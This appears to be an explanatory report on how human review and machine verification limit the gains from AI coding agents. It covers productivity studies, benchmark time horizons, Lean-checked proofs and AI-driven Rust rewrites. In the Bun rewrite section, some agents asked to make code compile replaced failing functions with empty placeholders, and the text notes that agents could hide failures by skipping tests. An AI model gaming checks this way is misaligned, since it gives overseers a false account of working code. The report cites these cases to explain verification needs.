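The estimate for releases is also less certain than the others. It covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, and it varies greatly between tools. Releases rose by 29 percent among users of Anthropic's Claude Code but hardly at all among users of OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's interactive agent. Quartz (2026) points out that code can take weeks or months to ship, so some of the gap may close with time.

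Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, but they did not measure review time. Design decisions, testing and coordination can also delay a release. A blog post about the study, also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), objects that software development isn't a simple sequence in which lines become files and files become commits, but it accepts that human approval and coordination absorb much of the gain.

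Some obstacles come after software is released. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any app store for which Demirer and colleagues had usage data. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have time to find and try more of them, a limit that faster code review would not remove.

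### How much unlimited code would be worth

Demirer and colleagues summarise the bottleneck with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines. At 1 or above, a large enough supply of one input can raise output without limit. An estimate of 0.25 means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human effort needed to turn it into a finished product.

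Their model treats software production as six stages, from lines of code to releases. At each stage after the first, people combine the output of the stage before with their own effort. If AI multiplies the incoming work by A and human effort at the stage stays the same, an elasticity of 0.25 means that the stage's output is multiplied by

(w × A^−3 + 1 − w)^(−1/3)

where w is the weight on the incoming work and 1 − w is the weight on human effort.

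If a review stage gives equal weight to code and reviewing (w = 0.5), doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 percent. With unlimited code, the term with A disappears and output is multiplied by the cube root of 2, a 26 percent increase, so most of the possible gain comes from the first doubling.

Demirer and colleagues' best estimate of w was 0.75, which raises the limit for a single stage to 59 percent. But code must pass through five such stages to become a release, and each one reduces the gain. With these values, even unlimited code would raise the number of releases by only about 9 percent. Interactive agents raised releases by more than that, 20 percent, because they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests.

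These limits assume that nobody changes jobs, because Demirer and colleagues hold human effort at the later stages fixed. They acknowledge that this is a significant simplification. The 26 percent is therefore best read as the limit for a firm that buys agents and leaves everyone in their old role. Under Amdahl's law, by contrast, a team that spent half its hours on coding and half on review could double its output if coding became instant, by moving all its coding hours to review.

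The 0.25 is also a rough estimate. Demirer and colleagues got it by fitting two parameters to the autocomplete results, an exercise they call suggestive. When they applied the fitted model to interactive agents, it underpredicted the gains in files, commits and pull requests by about two thirds. They expected this because agents assist with several stages, but it means the agent data don't confirm the estimate. Like Liang's model, theirs assumes that reviewing effort is proportional to the amount of AI output, so it can't show whether longer tasks take disproportionately long to check.

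### Moving people to review

In the November version of their paper, Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 22.7 percent after firms adopted agents, while reviewing labour rose by 43.4 percent. In the August version, they found no significant change in employment and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in firms' total workforce. Firms therefore seem to have reassigned existing staff to do most of the extra reviewing.

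If developers' total hours stayed the same and went only to coding and review, these two percentages would mean that review grew from about 34 to 49 percent of their time. Even if the firms then moved all remaining coding hours to review, review time could only roughly double. After that, output would grow only if each review took less time or the firms hired more reviewers.

New reviewers may not help much at first. According to Woodruff, people who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of the reviews in the November data. He argues that a firm's capacity for review depends on how many people understand each part of its software, and that hiring can't increase that number quickly. Agents could make this worse over time, because developers who write less of the code themselves have fewer chances to learn it.

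### Reviewing less

A firm can also accept more code by reviewing it less carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its engineers to double their output. A target like that gives reviewers a reason to approve changes quickly.

A firm with such a target might merge twice as many changes without finishing twice as much work. Merging comes before resolving an issue or publishing a release, and developers can merge more pull requests by splitting their work into smaller ones.

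Woodruff worries that managers will push for faster review without being able to tell whether the reviews are still good. Smaller changes and better tests reduce the time to approval, but so does approving code without reading it. Managers may not find out which happened until something breaks months later.

A reviewer who spends half as long on each change can review twice as many. A firm may reasonably accept this less thorough review for an internal tool but not for a payment system.

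### Automating review

Chen and Stratton simulated software output up to 2031. Output rises by 57.8 percent and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4 percent if review speeds up as quickly as coding. Under Amdahl's law, a 57.8 percent limit would mean that about 63 percent of current working hours go to work that AI can't speed up. These simulations depend on assumptions about how fast AI improves, and are much less certain than the measured effects of adoption.

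AI review tools are common, but firms don't use them for most of their code. By March 2026, nearly 80 percent of the firms in Chen and Stratton's data had used one. Pipeline Mag reports that the tools commented on only 10.8 percent of pull requests and wrote 23.3 percent of all review comments. Jellyfish's *The Real Impact of AI Code Review Agents* found that AI reviewers took part in 22 percent of reviews at the average firm that used them. People responded to 56 percent of the AI reviews, and only 18 percent seemed to lead to a code change.

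Jellyfish also published results from its own engineers. Over 53 days in early 2026, the 18 developers who used an AI reviewer called Bugbot submitted an average of 38.2 pull requests each, while the 54 who did not use it submitted 18.4. But the Bugbot users' pull requests were shorter, averaging 268 lines compared with 1,481 for the others. If these averages cover all pull requests, the Bugbot users submitted about 60 percent less code per person, despite submitting about twice as many pull requests. They may have been working in smaller steps, which makes changes easier to review. Jellyfish acknowledges that the two groups may have differed in other ways.

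*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers. Part of its evidence is their progress on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in open-source software. GPT-4 solved about 1.7 percent of the problems in an early test, while the best agents solved more than 70 percent by late 2025. This is strong evidence that agents have become better at writing code, but weaker evidence that they can review it, because an agent passes the benchmark by satisfying tests somebody else has written, whereas a reviewer has to notice what the tests leave out. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, AI reviewers accepted many faulty changes that had passed this kind of test.

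Better coding agents would still reduce the load on human reviewers. If the slowdown at Chen and Stratton's firms came from poor drafts, fewer mistakes would mean fewer repeat reviews. In the staffing example with a 10 percent review share, raising the pass rate from 50 to 90 percent would let one reviewer cover the work of 6.75 people instead of 3.75. Raising it above 90 percent could add less than one more person's work, and any gains beyond that would have to come from spending less time on each review.

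## Benchmarks: where horizons grow fastest and how checkable the work is

Machine checks save reviewers' time, and AI companies can also use them to train agents. Agents may therefore improve fastest at work that is easy to check. If so, agents fail most often at the work that takes people longest to review, which gives people two reasons not to delegate it.

There is good evidence that agents can handle longer tasks when a program can check the result, but much weaker evidence that their time horizons also grow faster on such tasks.

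### How cheap checks make agents better

In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed what he called "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He listed five properties that help: people agree on what a good answer is, they can check an answer quickly, they can check many answers at once, the check is rarely wrong, and it can rank answers by quality. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument that November. He wrote that AI automates what people can verify, whereas traditional software automates what programmers can specify.

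The argument depends on reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. Suppose a company wants to train a model on 100,000 attempts at ten-hour tasks. If a person spends two hours checking each attempt, the scoring takes 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work. A test suite can score them for the price of the computing.

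Agents can also use machine checks while they work. An agent writing a program can run the tests, read the error messages, change the code and try again hundreds of times before anyone looks at the result. An early mistake does less damage if a failing test exposes it, but an agent drafting a plan to enter a new market has no tests to run.

Some tasks offer only the first of these benefits. For example, a company may have an answer key for scoring attempts in training, but an agent doing similar work for a customer has no answer key.

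### Growth rates across nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared nine existing benchmarks, chosen because they had public scores for many leading models and some basis for estimating how long the tasks would take people. If a benchmark published results for individual tasks or difficulty levels, METR fitted its usual curve. If it published only an overall score, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as in its own suite (a k of about 0.87) and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

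Many of the human times were rough. For a mathematics exam with 15 questions and a three-hour limit, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. The main results were:

| Kind of work | 50 percent horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
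| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Self-driving fits Wei's law fairly well. Serious failures are rare and happen on real roads, so testing each new version takes a lot of driving. But self-driving also differs from the other domains in its hardware and safety requirements, and one slow domain is only weak evidence for the law.

The results for computer use fit less well. Programs score these benchmarks too, yet horizons were about two years behind those for software and mathematics, so automatic scoring evidently doesn't guarantee a long horizon. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two benchmarks, attributes 75 percent of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

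Time horizons are not meaningful for some kinds of work. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67 percent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its success would fall below 50 percent only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. But a video's length is a poor measure of how hard a question about it is, because a person can skip to the relevant part, and a question about a long film may take no more steps to answer than one about a short film. Similarly, the price of a freelance coding job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, the best models did almost as well on long questions as on short ones.

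METR used benchmarks for every domain except self-driving, so it could not tell how far time horizons on real tasks lag behind those on benchmarks, or whether the gap is a fixed multiple or grows over time.

### The same code, scored by tests and by people

A gap between different kinds of work has many possible explanations, but scoring the same work in two ways rules out most of them. METR first tried this with one model's attempts at 18 programming tasks, and scores were substantially lower when its own staff judged the code as a whole.

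For the follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written pull requests. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written each one. About nine in ten of the pull requests had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose problems people had screened for quality. In the main results, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests.

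Maintainers can also be strict or inconsistent with people's code. To allow for this, METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore gave a model a score of 50 percent if maintainers accepted its code 34 percent of the time. Even after this adjustment, scores based on maintainers' decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than scores based on tests.

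The gap was larger when METR converted the results into 50 percent horizons:

| Model | Horizon according to tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For a user with a review share of 20 percent, the break-even length is about five times the horizon. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length is about four hours if the code only has to pass the tests and 40 minutes if it has to satisfy a maintainer.

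The exact ratios are uncertain. The benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, and METR does not say whether it adjusted these horizons for the maintainers' strictness with human code. Most of the horizons also fall within or near the range of 2 to 30 minutes, where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so a modest difference in ability can change the horizon a great deal.

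Rejected code could still be useful. The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but others only because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 was noticeably weaker than Anthropic's models in this last respect. A human developer would usually get comments and revise the code, but the agents had one attempt. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of these problems.

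The study can't show whether horizons grow more slowly when people do the scoring. Scores based on the maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than scores based on tests, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. In one of the three projects, the scores based on maintainers' decisions rose faster. METR drew no conclusion from the difference in doubling times because its interval was so wide.

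METR also asked the maintainers how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. The post does not report their answers, which would give a review share for each change and, across changes of different lengths, an estimate of the review exponent.

### Horizons of months on tasks with good tests

Much larger differences may appear when agents can test their own work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued this in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering). He estimated that the best public models in March 2026 had a 50 percent horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas. His estimate assumes that the AI's budget is about what it would cost to pay a person for the same work.

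Greenblatt estimated that these horizons were around 20 times as long as those on METR's suite, after previously expecting a factor of four. At the time, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and 20 times that is about 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work.

Part of Greenblatt's evidence came from his own trials. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, then left a group of coordinated agents to work on two software projects, each of which he thought would take people 3 to 30 years. He judged that the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. In one project, the agents' version matched or beat a commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and poor code.

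They did much less well when progress depended on ideas. On an AI research problem that people had already heavily optimised, they made between a few days and a little over a week of progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were bad at choosing which ideas to pursue. Greenblatt also tried to automate small safety research projects. The main obstacle there was poor judgment, such as considering a result good when it was not.

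Greenblatt distinguishes tasks that an agent can check for itself, tasks that only its developers can check during training, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. He thinks agents' performance drops much more from the first kind to the second than from the second to the third. This would explain why agents can do so much better on his projects than on METR's suite, even though programs score both. It also suggests that users gain most where they can supply good tests at the start.

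However, the factor of 20 reflects more than verifiability. Greenblatt says the two sets of tasks also differ in how well they suit gradual improvement, and that the tasks in METR's suite that agents still fail are not typical software work.

One objection in the LessWrong discussion of the post is that these projects are easy to divide. Suppose a company wants to rebuild an existing program and has a complete set of tests. A newcomer could pick one failing test, look at how the original program behaves, write the missing code and rerun the tests to check that nothing else broke. After a few days, another newcomer could take over. A large team working this way might finish a project that takes years of labour without anyone working on it for more than a few days.

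By that standard, the agents' horizon would be days or a week, not months or years. The commenter added that such a team would probably make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover and write code that was hard to maintain, which is also how the AI-built programs tend to fail. Greenblatt largely agreed, but replied that a one-week horizon under this definition could have a much bigger practical effect than a one-week horizon on METR's scale.

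The objection also matters for checking. If tests check that the pieces of a project work together, a person can review it piece by piece, and the review exponent is likely to be close to 1 or lower. That exponent would not apply to a month of work whose parts cannot be tested separately.

Another commenter questioned the gap between horizons at different reliabilities. If an agent had the same small chance of failing at each step, its 50 percent horizon would be about 6.6 times its 90 percent horizon. Greenblatt expected 50 percent horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but 90 percent horizons of only hours or days. The ratio would be 125 if the 50 percent horizon were one working year (about 2,000 hours) and the 90 percent horizon were two working days (16 hours).

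The commenter argued that some tasks contain a "trap", a part that needs a new idea or good judgment and that the agent cannot get past. Greenblatt accepted this explanation. Retrying such tasks would rarely help, and an agent's success on one year-long project wouldn't show that it will manage the next.

Commenters also disputed how much labour the largest projects represent. Greenblatt estimated that a C compiler written almost entirely by Claude represented roughly a year of human work. A critic put it at only "a month+", noting that the compiler lacked some components and that the programs it compiled ran extremely slowly. Both figures are estimates, because nobody had timed a person on this project.

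### When people do the scoring

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and the models graded the arguments worse than people did.

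The models had still improved. METR rated the best recent evaluation designs, from models such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings can't be converted into a doubling time, so they don't show whether progress was slower than in coding. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

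The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, covers a broader range of work. It tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent succeeds if evaluators judge its work, from the client's point of view, to be at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

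The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent can be roughly compared with METR's trend. If all the projects were equally long and success followed METR's curve with k at 0.86, the rise would require a horizon about 47 times longer, or a doubling every two to two and a half months. That is faster than the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found on tasks with checkable answers. Much of the gain depends on one model, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21 percent, but a rise to 21 percent would still imply a doubling about every three months.

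This is the best evidence against the idea that horizons grow fast only where machines can do the scoring. It isn't decisive, because agents can test parts of some freelance projects themselves, for example by running a game they have made or inspecting an image of a design. Fast growth from a very low starting point may also reflect the removal of a few basic obstacles, such as an inability to open certain files. People still judged more than half of the best model's projects worse than the professional's, so clients would have to check them all.

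Results also vary widely within software. OpenAI published figures on its internal use of agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Inference code has to be correct and fast, and testing it thoroughly can require expensive hardware. That would fit the hypothesis, but the coding tasks may also have been longer or more difficult.

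### Other reasons why software is ahead

Software and mathematics have advantages besides machine checks. The internet contains a lot of code, often with tests and discussions of what went wrong, and many worked mathematical solutions. By contrast, few companies publish strategy documents with a record of whether the strategy worked. Greenblatt attributes agents' skill at finding security flaws partly to how much they know about the field.

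AI companies also have commercial reasons to concentrate on programming, since they can sell coding agents and use them to speed up their own research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly covering programming and mathematics. It noted that companies had deliberately targeted these fields and that answers in them are easy to check, so the data cannot separate the two explanations.

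Progress did not accelerate similarly on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempted without external tools, although a program can score those answers too. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of setup, but the data from before the newer training methods cover only about a year. If that explanation is right, automatic scoring helps only when companies choose to use it in training.

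Commercial focus alone doesn't guarantee fast growth either. Companies have spent heavily on self-driving and collected vast amounts of driving data, yet self-driving had the slowest-growing time horizon of the domains METR compared. A reasonable reading is that cheap checks lower the cost of improving an agent, and companies can make up for expensive checks by spending more, for example by paying experts to grade documents or designs. The gains on the Remote Labor Index and GDPval are consistent with this, but neither benchmark's results show how the companies trained their models.

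In METR's 2025 comparison, horizons for computer use were only about one to two and a half minutes. If the difficulty of computer use also levels off as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, as Fithian found for METR's tasks, its horizon could soon grow faster than the horizon for software even if the underlying ability doesn't improve any faster.

### Why most horizons describe work that is cheap to check

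Benchmarks need cheap scoring, so researchers measure horizons mainly on work that programs can score. Measuring long tasks is already expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Researchers pay that cost once, but they have to score the attempts of every new model. METR runs each model six times per task, so the 50 tasks would produce 300 attempts per model. If people scored them and the review share were 20 percent, scoring would take 6.4 hours per attempt and 1,920 hours per model, or about $600,000 at the same hourly rate. Scoring the 26 AI systems that Fithian analysed would take about 50,000 hours. A scoring program removes nearly all of this work, so benchmark designers have a strong reason to choose tasks that a program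 can score.

This selection affects growth rates as well as levels. METR points out that tasks that are cheap to run and score are also easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. It adds that researchers may create benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, so slow fields could be missing from the data. Management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, depend mainly on skills that METR's nine benchmarks hardly tested.

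Horizons are shorter on ordinary work than on benchmarks, but estimates of the gap vary widely, even for AI companies' own technical work. In early 2026, Greenblatt estimated that horizons on METR's suite were two or three times those on randomly chosen internal tasks. Naam compared 80 percent horizons for the same models and found that those inferred from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

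OpenAI's other results suggest that those estimates differ. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. On METR's curve, this implies a 50 percent horizon of about two and a half hours, roughly a tenth of the 27 hours METR found on tasks with checkable answers. The gap may be wider at 80 percent if real work contains more of the traps described in the discussion of Greenblatt's post.

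Even when a user's task closely resembles one in a benchmark, checking it may take more work per attempt, because a benchmark's tests are reused across many models and attempts. The user has to write tests for a single project, or let the agent write them and then check that they test the right things.

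## Very large AI outputs and how they were checked

In 2026, AI systems produced several pieces of work that were far too long for one person to read in a reasonable time. At 200 lines an hour, a speed often recommended for code review, one full-time reader would need this long to get through four of them once:

| Output | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| First proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 17 million | 42 years |
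| Shortened proof of the same result | 76,000 | 10 weeks |
| Bun, a JavaScript tool, rewritten in Rust | about 780,000 | 2 years |
| GitHub's Copilot agent software, rewritten in Rust | over 800,000 | 2 years |

Experts confirmed each proof within about a day, and the two programs were in use within months. Machine checks made this possible, but people still had to make sure the checks tested the right things.

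### A proof that nobody had read

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that the function is zero only at the negative even numbers and at complex numbers whose real part is one half. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He published it only as Lean code. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

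The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they confirmed: the formal statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that exact statement, and every step is valid. The list comes from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published eight days before the proof appeared.

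Computers did nearly all the work on the last three. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT logged the results as they came in. All 175,187 files compiled without errors on the day of the announcement, and two independently written proof checkers accepted the whole proof that evening. One took 28 minutes and the other just over three minutes, both on large machines. Dozens of other people also compiled the code.

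Nobody has to read a Lean proof to check it, because a proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It rejects the proof if any step fails, no matter who wrote the proof or how long it is. But the checker can have bugs, and Lean's had one earlier in 2026 that could have let a false proof through. The communities therefore used several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of these came with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Using several checkers this way gives much better protection than adding a second AI reviewer, which may miss the same errors as the first.

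Some results still needed interpretation. Two older checkers could not process the proof because, Sutherland explained, they did not support one construction in it. Five files exceeded another checker's step limit but passed with a higher limit.

A lack of computing power can also make checking difficult. In August 2026, Anthropic ran a team of Claude agents for about 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the agents produced 13 million lines of code. When the company asked Buzzard to look at the code, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

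### The statement, the definitions and the axioms

A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person has to decide whether the statement has the intended meaning. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib's version takes two lines and experts in number theory and Lean had already vetted it. A newcomer could still be puzzled that it excludes the number 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one.

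Buzzard gives an example of a Lean statement that looks right but is false. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. His Lean version uses "natural numbers" instead, which in Lean include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, there would be no cases to prove, and the checker would accept a trivial proof.

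The statement also relies on definitions, which can be much longer than the statement. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what Mathlib provides. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formally verified proof of the 15,000-page classification of finite simple groups. The definitions behind its statement take up around 5,600 lines, which would take 28 hours to read at 200 lines an hour. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. He considered the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement was right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

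Finally, someone has to check the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. If an author declared the Riemann hypothesis an axiom, Lean would accept a one-line proof of it. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so this check takes very little time. Alpöge's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

The shortened proof shows that this human work depends little on the proof's length. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted it on 25 November, again with Claude's help. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six checkers accepted it the next day. It is more than 200 times shorter than the original but states its theorems identically, so people had the same two-line statement to check. This fits the near-zero review exponent expected for a single theorem with a long proof.

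Understanding the proof takes work beyond checking it. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has posted a 265-page draft guide that he wrote with several AI systems. The guide covers only the zeta function and relies on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove. A mathematician who wants to use the proof's ideas elsewhere needs this kind of explanation, but the time it takes to write and read one is not counted as checking time.

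### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

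About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. A proof checker would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. We can't infer an error rate from three withdrawals out of 722, because one day is far too short for specialists to have read the roughly 400 manuscripts without code. At two days each, reading them all once would take a specialist more than three working years.

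The manuscripts with code need human attention too. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think the code proved the conjecture.

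By mid-November, no one had yet systematically done all of Buzzard's checks on these manuscripts, although he had no reason to expect failures. The Riemann hypothesis attracted dozens of volunteers within a day because it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Checking a collection of several hundred less famous results requires comparing several hundred statements with the papers.

### An old program as a specification

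Most software has no equivalent of Mathlib's two-line statement, but developers rewriting a program can check the new version against the old one. They can compare the two programs' results without deciding in advance what the right output is, and they can run the old program's tests on the new one.

Bun, which runs and packages JavaScript programs, had a large test suite. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, mainly because Rust prevents many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines over 11 days in May. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

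Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on the Rust version. On Linux, about 60,000 tests made almost 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on every platform. He also confirmed that the tests were running, since an agent could have hidden failures by skipping tests.

Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change, looking for differences between the old and new code. Sumner spent about three hours discussing translation rules with Claude before the work began, and then mostly monitored the process. When he asked the agents to make the code compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. Before merging, he read much of the new code alongside the original and checked whether the AI reviewers were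 catching discrepancies.

If Sumner worked 12 hours a day, he spent about 130 hours on the port before merging it, including time spent directing the agents and checking their work. That is roughly 2 percent of the 6,000 hours that three engineers would work in a year.

GitHub moved its Copilot runtime, the software that runs its coding agent, from TypeScript to Rust piece by piece (Toub, 2026, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*). The old and new parts worked together during the change, and GitHub kept releasing new versions. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, and used automated tests and human review.

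This approach let GitHub test each new part inside a working product, but the parts were still large. The 128 pull requests contained more than 800,000 lines, an average of over 6,000 per pull request, which is at least 15 times the upper limit that Smart Bear recommended after the Cisco study. Reading everything at 200 lines an hour would have taken about seven full-time reviewers all 14.5 weeks. Unless GitHub assigned that many, it must have relied on the tests for much of the checking.

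Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes Toub's estimate that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two, whereas a single developer did most of the work in a few months. News coverage credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use, a headline that Jovanović (2026) questions in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. Toub's wording is consistent with substantial help from others, so the developer's months do not measure the total time people spent on the project.

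### What Bun's tests missed

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions (faults that the rewrite had introduced), and the team had fixed them all. In one case, the Zig code performed an action inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. The matching Rust command looks almost the same, but Rust removes it from the version that users receive. This also removed the action, which broke automatic page updates for some web developers. The fault did not occur in the debugging version.

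In another case, the agents had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used as much as 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The tests evidently never exceeded the lower limit, but some real projects did.

An old program is also an imperfect specification because it has its own faults. The port copied an off-by-one error from the Zig code, and the lower filename limit then exposed it. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, says that the quality of Bun's code had long worried the Zig team. Kelley created Zig, which Bun abandoned, so he is hardly a neutral observer. Still, for any faithful port, matching the original guarantees at most that the new program is no worse.

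Nineteen regressions is a small number for a program of this size, but it includes only the faults that people had found, and Bun had not yet made a stable release of the Rust version. That version had some large-scale use in Anthropic's Claude Code, which had run on it since 17 June. Willison (2026) independently confirmed this by finding the names of Bun's Rust files inside the Claude Code program. But Claude Code uses only some of Bun's features, so this use could not reveal every fault.

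The stable version, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. During that time, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and tested Bun's parsers with generated inputs, which led to about 15 further fixes. The team also added features and fixed older bugs, so the port does not account for the whole delay. A later release, Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026), fixed 166 issues, but that total does not separate faults in the port from other issues.

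Including the work after the merge could raise the estimate of human effort. Bun 1.4's announcement has five authors. If five people had spent half their time checking and repairing the port during those 14 weeks, they would have added 1,400 hours, and the total would be about a quarter of the 6,000 hours instead of 2 percent. The true figure is unknown, but the 11 days leave out some of the human work.

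### When the changes never stop

People can concentrate on testing a port once it is finished, but agents that work continuously keep producing new work to check. Anthropic reports that it merges more than 30,000 code changes a day, up from about 2,500. If a person spent ten minutes checking each change, 2,500 a day would take about 52 people working eight-hour days, and 30,000 would take 625.

The Bun project, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, is one example. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open pull requests from the project's AI account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, an increase of about 67 a day. Spending ten minutes on each additional pull request would take about 11 hours a day and would only keep the backlog from growing. Some of the changes may not be worth merging, but someone or something has to decide which.

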